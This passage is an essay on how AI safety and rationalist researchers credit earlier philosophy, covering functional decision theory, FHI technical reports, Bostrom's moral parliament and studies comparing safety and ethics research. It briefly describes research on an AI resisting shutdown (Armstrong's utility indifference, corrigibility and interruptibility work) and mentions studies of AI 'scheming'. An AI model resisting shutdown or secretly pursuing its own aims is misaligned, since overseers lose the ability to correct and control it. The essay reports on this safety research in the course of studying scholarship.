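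The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), found a similar gap. He noted that many people in the rationalist community took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. His best-known objection is a case in which a person can see a bomb in the left-hand box and can pay $100 to take the right-hand box instead. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying she put the bomb there because she expected the person to choose the right. Under FDT, the person should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because people whose procedure leads them to choose the left almost never find a bomb in it.

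MacAskill also thought that some standard distinctions from moral philosophy would have cleared up the claim that followers of FDT "get more utility". Moral philosophers distinguish between which acts are right and which decision procedure a person should follow. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is whatever produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by keeping promises without calculating. In MacAskill's view, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argued that FDT is a good procedure to have, whereas followers of CDT and EDT are making claims about which acts are rational. If so, the two sides are not direct rivals. He suggested that someone could accept CDT's account of which acts are rational and still think it best to be the sort of person who cooperates.

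Abram Demski, who also worked on decision theory at MIRI, had told MacAskill that FDT should do well when judged by the probabilities an agent holds before the problem begins. MacAskill found it striking that the paper did not mention this standard. Demski replied that FDT was deliberately somewhat vague because the term covered several theories, and that Dai's updateless theory made the standard clear. The paper thus omitted both the philosophers' distinctions and some of the best arguments its authors' colleagues had developed informally. Academic readers new to the subject had no reason to look for those arguments on a forum.

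### The paper that a journal accepted

MIRI had announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017, before the preprint of *Functional Decision Theory* came out. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduces Soares's co-author, Ben Levinstein, as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Yudkowsky and Soares had both given MIRI as their affiliation, but Levinstein worked outside the institute and specialized in the field whose journals they wanted to reach.

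*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a 30-page paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, uses problems like the one in its title to argue against CDT and EDT, and presents FDT as the solution. In the title problem, Death has predicted which city a person will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whether the person decides to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, the decision is a reason to think the other city would have been safer. A person who follows CDT therefore regrets either decision as soon as they make it.

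Having a specialist as co-author did not change how the authors treated the precedents. A 2019 draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless one, developed through largely unpublished discussion. One sentence then adds that Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier "and others" had proposed related ideas. The anonymised manuscript for *The Journal of Philosophy* keeps that sentence but moves the citations into footnotes. Spohn and Gauthier get the same brief mention as in the rejected paper, which also cited Spohn's 2012 paper and Gauthier's 1994 article. Fisher is not named.

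*Cheating Death in Damascus* did tone down one claim that Schwarz had criticised in the other paper. He had objected that most followers of CDT and EDT do not accept the supposed counterexamples to their theories. The 2017 abstract called the counterexamples "fatal", but that word was gone by 2020. Levinstein, Soares or a referee may have prompted the change, which affects how fairly the paper describes its opponents rather than whom it credits.

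A leading philosophy journal was willing to publish FDT with a single sentence on its closest precedents, provided that the rest of the paper was good enough. The accepted paper apparently did not need to discuss Spohn and Gauthier more fully than the preprint did, which suggests that refereeing was not what made authors engage with precedents. The manuscript also hid the authors' citations of their own work, so a referee who respected the anonymity would not have judged it by MIRI's reputation.

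Readers of the published version can't tell whether its referees asked about Fisher or were satisfied with "and others", because journals normally keep referees' reports private. Schwarz doesn't usually publish his either, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had won so little support inside it. If two unknown philosophers had submitted the same paper, only they and the editors would have learned that it overlooked Fisher.

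## How the Future of Humanity Institute cited in journals, reports and blog posts

FHI's philosophers had the training and academic surroundings that most of MIRI's researchers lacked, but they also wrote reports and blog posts without outside review. If training and surroundings determine how well people credit earlier work, they should have credited it about equally well wherever they published. If the format matters more, they should have cited less where nobody expected citations.

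### Papers for the faculty

According to Sandberg, FHI was short of money in its first years, and its few researchers felt "strongly constrained" to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarly. Sometimes they wrote on less relevant topics to bring in money. FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a study of human enhancement funded by the European Union. The researchers produced the "deliverables" they owed and tried to keep some time for the questions that interested them most.

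The same pressure affected hiring. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that those members could understand. Ough describes Sandberg explaining some neuroscience to the philosophy faculty's staff at his own interview.

Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, with another 32 papers in preparation. FHI was publishing about two journal papers a month, so its researchers regularly dealt with referees. By Muehlhauser's account, MIRI had not published a journal paper in its first ten years. FHI's totals don't show whom its researchers cited.

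Yet Sandberg also says FHI gave little weight to "the normal academic game", credentials and mainstream acceptance. Both descriptions can be true if the pressure came from outside the institute and eased over time. Ough reports that Bostrom's staff had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways. After *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, FHI also had more money, and Open Philanthropy's grants left it free to choose its own topics. If outside pressure was the main reason FHI's researchers cited earlier work, they should have cited less of it in later years.

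### Twenty-six technical reports

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) issued 26 numbered technical reports between 2008 and 2024, fewer than the number of journal papers it produced in its first 21 months. FHI's *Archived Papers* explains that some papers were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. But a few reports later appeared in journals, including *Racing to the Precipice* and Bostrom's report on openness in AI development, which *Global Policy* published a year after FHI issued it.

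Counting the citations in two of FHI's best-known reports would reveal little about whether it neglected moral philosophers, because both reports deal mainly with technical questions. The closest precedents for Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation are in neuroscience and computing. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler criticised safety researchers for assuming that an advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. His argument, which is largely about engineering, was that companies were more likely to build many separate AI services, and that these could do most of the same work with less risk.

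Bostrom's journal paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is closer to philosophy. It defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. It also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different goals would tend to want some of the same means, such as resources. Sandberg describes this work as formalising discussions already under way in the young AI safety community, so on his account some of the paper's closest predecessors were informal. An academic referee would have been more likely to notice a missing citation to a philosopher than a missing citation to a forum post.

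Sandberg's report wrongly credits FHI with three of Bostrom's earlier ideas. It lists existential risk, astronomical waste and differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) among the concepts "originally invented at FHI", which opened in 2005. But Sandberg traces existential risk and differential technological development to a paper Bostrom published in 2002, and he describes Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste as "pre-FHI". A referee could have caught the mistake by comparing the text with the footnotes. Sandberg does warn readers that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic.

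### Armstrong's reports and papers

Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote six of the 26 reports. In the first, *Utility indifference* (2010), he looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to whether some event happens. An AI with the goal of finishing a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its designers adjust its goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not they switch it off, it no longer has that reason.

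Armstrong pursued related ideas in the 2015 corrigibility paper with MIRI researchers, and in a 2016 conference paper with Laurent Orseau on agents that people can safely interrupt. This line of work therefore took about five years to get from an in-house report to outside reviewers. Sandberg explains that FHI researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly because people who built AI doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Reviewers at those conferences could point out relevant computer science that a paper had failed to cite, but had no particular reason to know the philosophy.

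Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is more philosophical. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about what probability a person who wakes up in one of these rooms should assign to tails. Some say it is still 1/2, while others say it is 2/3 because tails produces twice as many people in that position.

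Armstrong thought one could work out what the person should do without settling the probability. Suppose each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Identical people will make the same choice, so on tails both will buy or neither will. If they care about the total winnings, a ticket at price *x* is worth buying when

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* > 0,

which means any price below about 67p. If they care about the average winnings, the 2 disappears and they should pay no more than 50p. The first group bets as though the probability of tails were 2/3 and the second as though it were 1/2, but they differ only in what they value.

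Armstrong discussed the theory on LessWrong, and FHI issued reports on it in 2012 (*Anthropics: why Probability isn't enough*) and 2017. He presented the theory as an answer to Sleeping Beauty, an established philosophical puzzle, so readers could look up the earlier literature by name. Yudkowsky's readers could not do the same with "volition" or "godshatter". A post that uses the standard name for a problem can therefore help readers find earlier work, as a reference list does, though it does not credit anyone for a particular argument.

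### A parliament of moral theories

The clearest case of an idea moving between formats at FHI is one that Bostrom (2009) posted on Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009. In *Moral uncertainty*, he asked what people should do if they do not know which moral theory is correct. They cannot simply multiply each theory's verdict by its probability and add up the results. Suppose an act adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Someone unsure whether the total or the average matters has no obvious way to compare the 5 with the 2. Some moral theories also reject this kind of calculation.

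Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A small delegation can concede issues it considers minor in return for support on the ones it considers most important. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. The parliament might let this person live selfishly, except for donating part of their income to research on existential risk.

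The voting rule relies on deceiving the delegates. They believe that a lottery will decide each issue, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins. If the delegates knew this, a bloc with 51 per cent could ignore everyone else. Because they expect a lottery, even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with a small one.

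Bostrom cited no earlier work. He mentioned that he and Ord had arguments against several other solutions, but didn't say who had proposed them. Philosophers had already published on his problem. Edward Gracely's 1996 paper, for example, was about the "noncomparability" of judgements made by different ethical theories. Gracely also defended a version of following whichever theory one thinks most likely, an approach Bostrom dismissed as dangerously extreme.

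In the comments, Bostrom warned against translating Kant's ban on lying into an infinitely bad score. Anyone who gave Kant even a 0.01 per cent chance of being right would then have to obey him. This resembles an objection now called fanaticism, which later writers trace to a 2006 paper by Jacob Ross. Ted Lockhart had published a book on moral uncertainty with Oxford University Press in 2000.

Bostrom probably knew of at least some of the work he left out, because he and Ord were writing a paper on the subject. More likely, he saw the post as a progress report and meant to leave the references for the paper. He called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and asked readers for better ideas. He also used the standard term in his title, and anyone who searched for it could have found Lockhart's book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. The parliament itself seems to have been new, but Bostrom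 didn't credit earlier work on the problem it was meant to solve.

Ord had also left out Railton's name when he summarised Yudkowsky's metaethics on the blog in 2008. The conventions of blogging explain these omissions better than a lack of training does, since Bostrom and Ord were both trained in philosophy.

### What readers lacked for twelve years

The formal account did not appear until 2021. Before that, people who wanted to use the parliament had little more than the post and its comments. When Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted the parliament for their 2013 reply to Sobel, they had no detailed rules to work from and no published study of where the model went wrong.

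A commenter on Bostrom's post had already pointed out that delegates who believe in the lottery may split their votes disastrously. Suppose nine theories have 9 delegates each, and all 81 delegates consider some act terrible. Each theory's delegates favour a different one of nine acceptable alternatives, but care little which of them wins. The other 19 delegates want the terrible act. If the 81 believe in the lottery, they think the act has a 19 per cent chance however they divide their votes, so they see no need to agree on an alternative. Each group votes for its favourite, and the terrible act wins with 19 votes against 9 for each alternative.

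LessWrong users later tried to work out the parliament's rules together. One suggested starting from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory. Another sketched a proof that the parliament could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These contributions were useful, but they were buried in a long thread where philosophers were unlikely to look.

richard_ngo (2019), in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, asked the EA Forum for something better. The idea came up often among effective altruists, but the most cited source was still Bostrom's post, and richard_ngo was surprised to find no papers that developed it. The search had turned up only the LessWrong thread and some slides by Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. A user called trammell replied that Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, had a paper under review that would formalise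 the idea "a bit more".

### A draft without Bostrom's parliament

A draft of that paper was already online. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Let *uᵢ(a)* be how good option *a* is according to theory *i*, *dᵢ* how good the outcome would be by that theory's standards if the negotiation failed, and *pᵢ* the probability the person gives the theory. The person should choose the option with the highest value of

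(*u₁(a)* − *d₁*)^*p₁* × (*u₂(a)* − *d₂*)^*p₂* × …

The exponents give more weight to theories the person thinks more likely. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that is nearly worthless according to one theory gets a low score, however good it is according to the others, so the method tends to favour compromises. It also does not require comparing one theory's units with another's, since changing the scale of a theory's values does not change which option scores highest.

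The formula revealed a difficulty with the bargaining that Bostrom had described. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one person is slightly better, and giving the money to reduce extinction risk is much better. Under common-sense morality, giving it to homeless people is slightly better, and not killing is much better.

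If Jenny treats these as a single decision, each theory can prevail on the choice that matters most under it. She lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, an outcome that scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If she takes the two decisions separately, no trade is possible, and under the formula she should toss a coin each time. Bostrom had said that a weak theory could win on important issues by giving way on others. In this model, that works only when the person considers several decisions together, and nobody can consider a lifetime's decisions at once. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of the main rival approach, which compares options by their expected moral value, is better.

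The draft has 74 references, including two self-citations. About 25 are to work on moral uncertainty and about 17 are to work on bargaining theory. None is to Bostrom's post or the parliamentary model. It does cite Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", which appeared in the journal *Analysis* in the same year as the post. The draft states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet explored applying bargaining theory to moral uncertainty.

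That may be true if "explored" means working out the mathematics. But Bostrom had described a parliament of bargaining delegates in 2009, and a LessWrong commenter had already named the solution that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used. They almost certainly knew about the parliament, since Greaves had made slides about it and Cotton-Barratt worked at Bostrom's institute. Philip Trammell, whom they thank in the draft, is presumably the user "trammell" who wrote on the EA Forum that their paper formalised the parliament.

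The draft names many more philosophers than Bostrom's post does, but it omits the closest informal precedent. Perhaps a metaphor in a blog post did not seem to need a citation in a paper for philosophers.

### The 2021 report

Newberry and Ord (2021) finally presented the model formally in an FHI technical report, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They credit Bostrom with first suggesting the parliament in 2006 and Ord with helping to develop it, and they cite the 2009 post. The report has 20 references, including three self-citations. Fifteen are to work on moral uncertainty, the earliest by the Catholic theologian Bartolomé de Medina in 1577. Five of these were available to Bostrom when he wrote the post.

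Newberry and Ord name the rival theories and discuss them. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, listed from most to least enjoyable for her. She gives 40 per cent probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that also counts both, and 20 per cent to a strict ban on eating pork.

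If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. If she also takes into account how serious a wrong choice would be under each theory, she probably orders the curry. The parliament would probably choose the curry too, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

Newberry and Ord explain what is wrong with each rival. For example, someone may be 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divide that equally among ten versions, leaving only 9 per cent for each. Their favourite theory could then be egoism, at 10 per cent. Bostrom mentioned arguments of this kind in 2009 but did not give them.

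Newberry and Ord also acknowledge weaknesses in their own proposal. If three theories with equal numbers of delegates rank three options in a cycle, one two-thirds majority will prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of possible selves could have the same problem. Newberry and Ord also point out that a parliament that decides each issue separately may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series, while one that decides everything at once is too complicated to use.

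So the report supplied most of the references missing from the post, even though no outside referee had to approve it. Pressure to write for academics doesn't explain the difference, since FHI's researchers were under less of it when the report was written than when Bostrom wrote his post. Writing in the form of a paper seems to have been enough to make Ord and Newberry provide references.

The repair was incomplete, however. One way to compare theories is to treat their best options as equally good and their worst as equally bad. Newberry and Ord introduce this as something "you might suggest". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt connect the idea with Lockhart's 2000 book, but Newberry and Ord cite only a 1977 paper by Lockhart.

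They list Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft in their references but never mention it in the text, even where they discuss the problem that the draft illustrates with the example of Jenny. They also don't cite the LessWrong thread where a commenter had sketched the argument about cycles. They keep Bostrom's pretended lottery without answering the objection about split votes, which a reader had raised in a comment on the post they cite.

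A referee might have asked about some of these things. An editor would probably have noticed that the reference list includes a book by Lara Buchak that the text never cites, and that the recommended citation on the first page misspells Newberry's name. But ignorance of the academic literature can't explain why the text doesn't discuss Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft, since Newberry and Ord listed it in the references and thanked Cotton-Barratt for one of the arguments.

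### Bostrom's name in the journal version

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, opens its abstract by crediting "Nick Bostrom and others" with the comparison to a parliament, then calls their approach extremely underspecified. The paper now presents its mathematics as a way of filling that gap. The abstract on the web page for the working paper of the same title (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) does not mention Bostrom or a parliament.

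The causal hypothesis predicts this sort of change. The two academics had known about the parliament for years but gave it a prominent place only in the refereed version. A referee may have asked them to explain how their model differed from Bostrom's, or they may have decided to do so themselves after Newberry and Ord published a report they could cite. But the hypothesis concerns bloggers who fail to credit philosophers, and here two academics had failed to credit a blog post.

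## Forum posts or papers: the dispute since 2017

In MIRI's 2011 debate about journals, people who preferred blogging mostly argued that journal articles took too much effort and had too little influence. In 2017 Wei Dai, who had introduced updateless decision theory in a LessWrong post, went further. He claimed that open discussion online was better than refereeing before publication at filtering out bad work and drawing attention to good work.

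### What one reader can find

Wei Dai was answering academics who said that without peer review they would be overwhelmed by submissions from cranks and from people repeating old ideas. He said he could easily judge LessWrong posts in his own specialty and relied on votes and comments for the rest. Each specialist sees all the unfiltered work in the field, so only one has to recognise a promising idea and comment on it for the others to take notice. Comments are also public, so careless ones damage the commenter's reputation.

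Forum review is better at identifying good ideas than at checking whether they are new. A rediscovered idea is often a good one, so readers who don't know its history have good reason to vote for it. A single reader can point out the earlier work, but only if they know it, and for three years nobody on LessWrong had pointed out Spohn's. Commenting in public may discourage careless criticism, but commenters don't lose standing for failing to mention a missing reference.

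An academic in the thread replied that sorting through posts takes so much effort that academics, himself included, had given up on it. Wei Dai suggested that a busy academic could read only posts with many votes or with praise from people they trust. That would save time, but outsiders, who are most likely to know of precedents unfamiliar to insiders, would then rely on insiders to choose what they read.

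Another participant had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. Each reviewer had to answer set questions and write a couple of pages, and the author thought they might have ignored the article if he had just posted it somewhere. Peer review can also help identify precedents, because it obliges specialists to read work they would not have chosen.

A leading LessWrong contributor found it very discouraging to post something and get no response, even when the topic excited him. He thought publications and citations could motivate people because many want the status they bring. Wei Dai admitted that status motivated him too, and doubted that he would have developed his decision theory without forums and mailing lists. But he feared that rewarding publication would bring in academia's bad incentives, such as writing papers to raise citation counts.

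The kind of reward also affects who has a reason to complain about a missing reference. Academics whose careers depend on citations lose out when a later author overlooks their work. On a forum, votes go to whoever wrote the post, and a philosopher who has never heard of LessWrong will not notice that a post there failed to cite them.

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum made much the same choice as Wei Dai. The forum officially opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller one from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. In a version of that page, Pablo (2022) quotes the founders as writing that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They now preferred a forum because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

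The founders' successors have not opened this form of review to everyone. Transformer reports that new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A philosopher who spots a precedent can comment on LessWrong, but would have to write about alignment to join the more selective forum.

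*Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the EA Forum, defends peer review on the grounds that many communities have tried to design the best institution for finding the truth together, and peer review has spread to nearly every academic discipline. The post adds that governments rely on it whenever they can. This argument is reasonable for decision-makers who cannot judge technical work themselves, but an institution can spread because it is useful to them and still be mediocre at catching missing citations.

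### Krueger's case for papers

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI researcher who is now a professor at the University of Montreal, argued for papers in a post on LessWrong. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities and the large AI companies to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, the reasons they gave him for not doing so were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

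Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. He concluded that incentives were the obstacle and that funders should therefore pay only for work outsiders could follow. He also offered the cynical thought that researchers who don't publish are protected from competition, because newcomers have to ask them about the work and nobody more skilled turns up to show that it is wrong or obsolete. He said he was not accusing anyone of intending this.

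One of his supporters, who wrote for both forums and refereed outlets, applied the argument to precedents. This commenter thought it was easy to believe you are making progress when referees would quickly reject the work for duplicating something you have never heard of. Another reader gave the example of a series of LessWrong discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before. The reader named no earlier paper, so it is hard to tell whether the discussions had missed a precedent or only a general approach.

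Several forum authors disagreed with Krueger. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought waiting for referees made the exchange of ideas absurdly slow. This author also said that anyone can read the comments on a post, while experts discuss journal articles in private. Another had worked full-time on neuroscience and alignment for two years without submitting a refereed paper on the subject, and estimated that submitting such papers could halve the amount of research some people got done. This author instead wrote posts for neuroscientists, sometimes emailed them for comments before publishing a post about their work, and asked them questions about their papers. Some replied that nobody except collaborators and referees seemed to have read the paper so closely.

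Muehlhauser had recommended this kind of correspondence to MIRI in 2011. But it only works if the author already knows whom to ask. Krueger's supporter pointed out that most people on the forum did far less to seek out experts.

The conferences Krueger had in mind might not have helped much with philosophy. A commenter who agreed with him wanted alignment writers to compare their work with earlier research, but added that the machine learning community was itself bad at this. Others suggested preprints as a compromise. Writing these might at least encourage the thoroughness Muehlhauser had gained from writing papers.

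### A community with its own sources

By then, outside critics were studying the forums as part of a larger system. In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four "core sites" of this community, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of them worked: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

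Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and then reads safety papers that others post on those forums. On this account, papers and forums reinforce each other, so a researcher can switch from posts to papers and keep the same readers and sources.

Critics mainly object that the community's moral convictions have become fused with its claims to knowledge, and that large donations have spread both. According to Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), they also object that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. Silva and Oduro themselves describe the community as insular, with its own terminology and sources.

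Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other research communities in depth, so their study cannot show that safety researchers are more closed than, say, moral philosophers. The study appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, contributors to that issue worried that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, refereed publications in that field also leave out some views.

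### Publishing in 2025 and 2026

Transformer's article on insularity, apparently from late 2025, consists mainly of interviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. The article also mentions a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language from 50 years ago. They feared that safety researchers would repeat its mistakes by reading too much into behaviour they expected to see. Few referees at a machine learning conference would be likely to think of this precedent.

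Companies also restricted what their staff could publish, starting in about 2022, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said that people avoided projects they thought the company would not let them publish.

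When a company keeps a result private, nobody outside can cite it, so an academic who later reaches the same result will look like the first, however widely they have read. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from anonymous recollections of one company. According to those recollections, review there could stop a paper from being published without improving its references.

Companies also publish a good deal of research on their own websites. *Rise of the Community Champions* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind increasingly do this, but gives no figures. Anthropic released its 2025 recommendations for safety research on its own site.

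When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no refereed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers to an earlier, mostly refereed collection. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, MIRI and FHI. MIRI has thus published papers as well as posts, although Wei Dai said in 2017 that Yudkowsky himself was publishing mostly on Arbital.

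A new journal, Alignment Journal, is trying to combine the two systems. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) argue that forums and preprints are fast but give outsiders no reliable sign of quality, while reviewers at other venues have little reason to do the job well. The journal plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and to announce submissions publicly so that researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers. This would preserve the chance, raised by Wei Dai, that one well-read person notices something.

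One of the reviewers will write a public abstract for each accepted paper, covering its weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work. Readers would learn some of what reviewers normally keep private, as they did when Schwarz posted his report on functional decision theory. Authors may withdraw a paper if they cannot accept the wording, so abstracts that identify the most embarrassing precedents might never be published.

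Alignment Journal welcomes work that connects alignment with decision theory or moral philosophy, including metaethics. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Whether its reviewers find philosophical precedents will depend on whom it recruits. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers answered that a journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field, and that seeming even slightly soft could harm a new technical journal. The reader said that Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, which had overlooked Spohn, might be an example worth including.

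### Safety papers and ethics papers

Three recent studies compare safety research with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI ethics differs from moral philosophy, but it is the closest field with a large refereed literature. If forums caused the separation between safety researchers and others, that separation should be small among authors who publish at the same conferences.

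In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 per cent of the selected papers contained keywords from both fields. Among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one field.

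They also measured how often chains of co-authors connected the two fields. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, moderately below the 21.5 per cent they found when they assigned the field labels at random.

Their claim that the fields depend on a few fragile links is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were random. Most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. About half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields.

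Safety researchers in universities and companies seem to be closer to each other. *What holds AI safety together?* analysed 200 safety papers and found that these researchers form distinct clusters, but that over 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Much of the connection comes from people who have changed employers.

To study where papers appear, Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics. The three conferences devoted to ethics published 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 2.9 per cent. They also published 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the sample, so the low count does not suggest that safety researchers avoided them.

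Silva and Oduro's evidence on vocabulary is stronger. Only 8.8 per cent of safety abstracts use the language of ethics. Their concern is racism against Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts names a Black community. Several papers, presented as ethics research, have found that methods for making language models less toxic or better aligned harm speakers of African American English. A safety researcher who uses safety terms to search for work on alignment training could easily miss these papers.

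Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the subjects of AI ethics and AI safety papers have become more similar. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers by converting each title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning. The average similarity rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers, although they note that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike. Both fields now study how to explain a model's decisions, how to make benchmarks reliable and how to prevent misuse.

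Two groups that study the same problems but rarely write together are more likely to repeat each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people who share conferences without really talking may "rediscover" concepts without citing one another, but they did not measure how often this happens. None of the three studies counts citations between the fields, and few joint papers don't necessarily mean few citations, since people often cite researchers they would never write a paper with.

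The separation has therefore persisted since the move to papers, at least in who works with whom. This counts against the causal hypothesis, because Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out preprints and still found a divide. But nobody has made the same measurement on forum posts, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded because such posts usually lack the necessary records. If the divide is wider there, refereeing may have narrowed it in papers. Researchers may also have formed their habits on forums and kept them when they began to write papers.

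Conference refereeing might well not change such habits. As Alignment Journal points out, conferences can draw their reviewers from the people who submit papers, so the referees of a safety paper may have read much the same work as its author. The new journal wants reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, but for now it is unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI.

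Most of the safety research that has moved into conferences is also unlike MIRI's early work. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Only 37 papers in six years concern agent foundations, the theoretical study of rational agents that is closest to what MIRI did, while 313 of the ethics papers are about moral and philosophical foundations. So conference referees have had few chances to tell researchers who continue Yudkowsky and Soares's work which philosophers they have failed to cite.

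## How often refereed fields overlook earlier work

If alignment writers neglected philosophy because they had no referees, refereed fields should neglect earlier work less. Nobody appears to have measured how often philosophers or AI researchers miss a direct precedent, but several studies have counted what they cite, and others have compared papers before and after refereeing.

### Philosophy in English

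*The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues, 2017) examined twelve of the most prestigious English-language philosophy journals. These include *Mind*, where Leslie published his example of the clone, and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which later accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A coder who knew the field recorded the date and original language of every work cited in 93 research articles. For nearly all the journals, these articles came from the latest issue as of September 2016.

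Only 90 of the 3,556 citations (3 per cent) were to works originally in another language, even counting translations. Sixty-eight of the articles (73 per cent) cited none.

| Cited work first appeared | Originally in English | Originally in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | 12 | 51 |
| 1850–1945 | 61 | 30 |
| 1946–1999 | 1,228 | 8 |
| 2000–2016 | 2,165 | 1 |

These philosophers read Greek, Latin, German and French classics but almost nothing their contemporaries wrote in other languages. This is partly because most scholars since the Second World War have used English to reach an international audience. But at least 27 per cent of the journals in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophy, publish in other languages, and philosophers who write in Chinese or Spanish cite work from several traditions.

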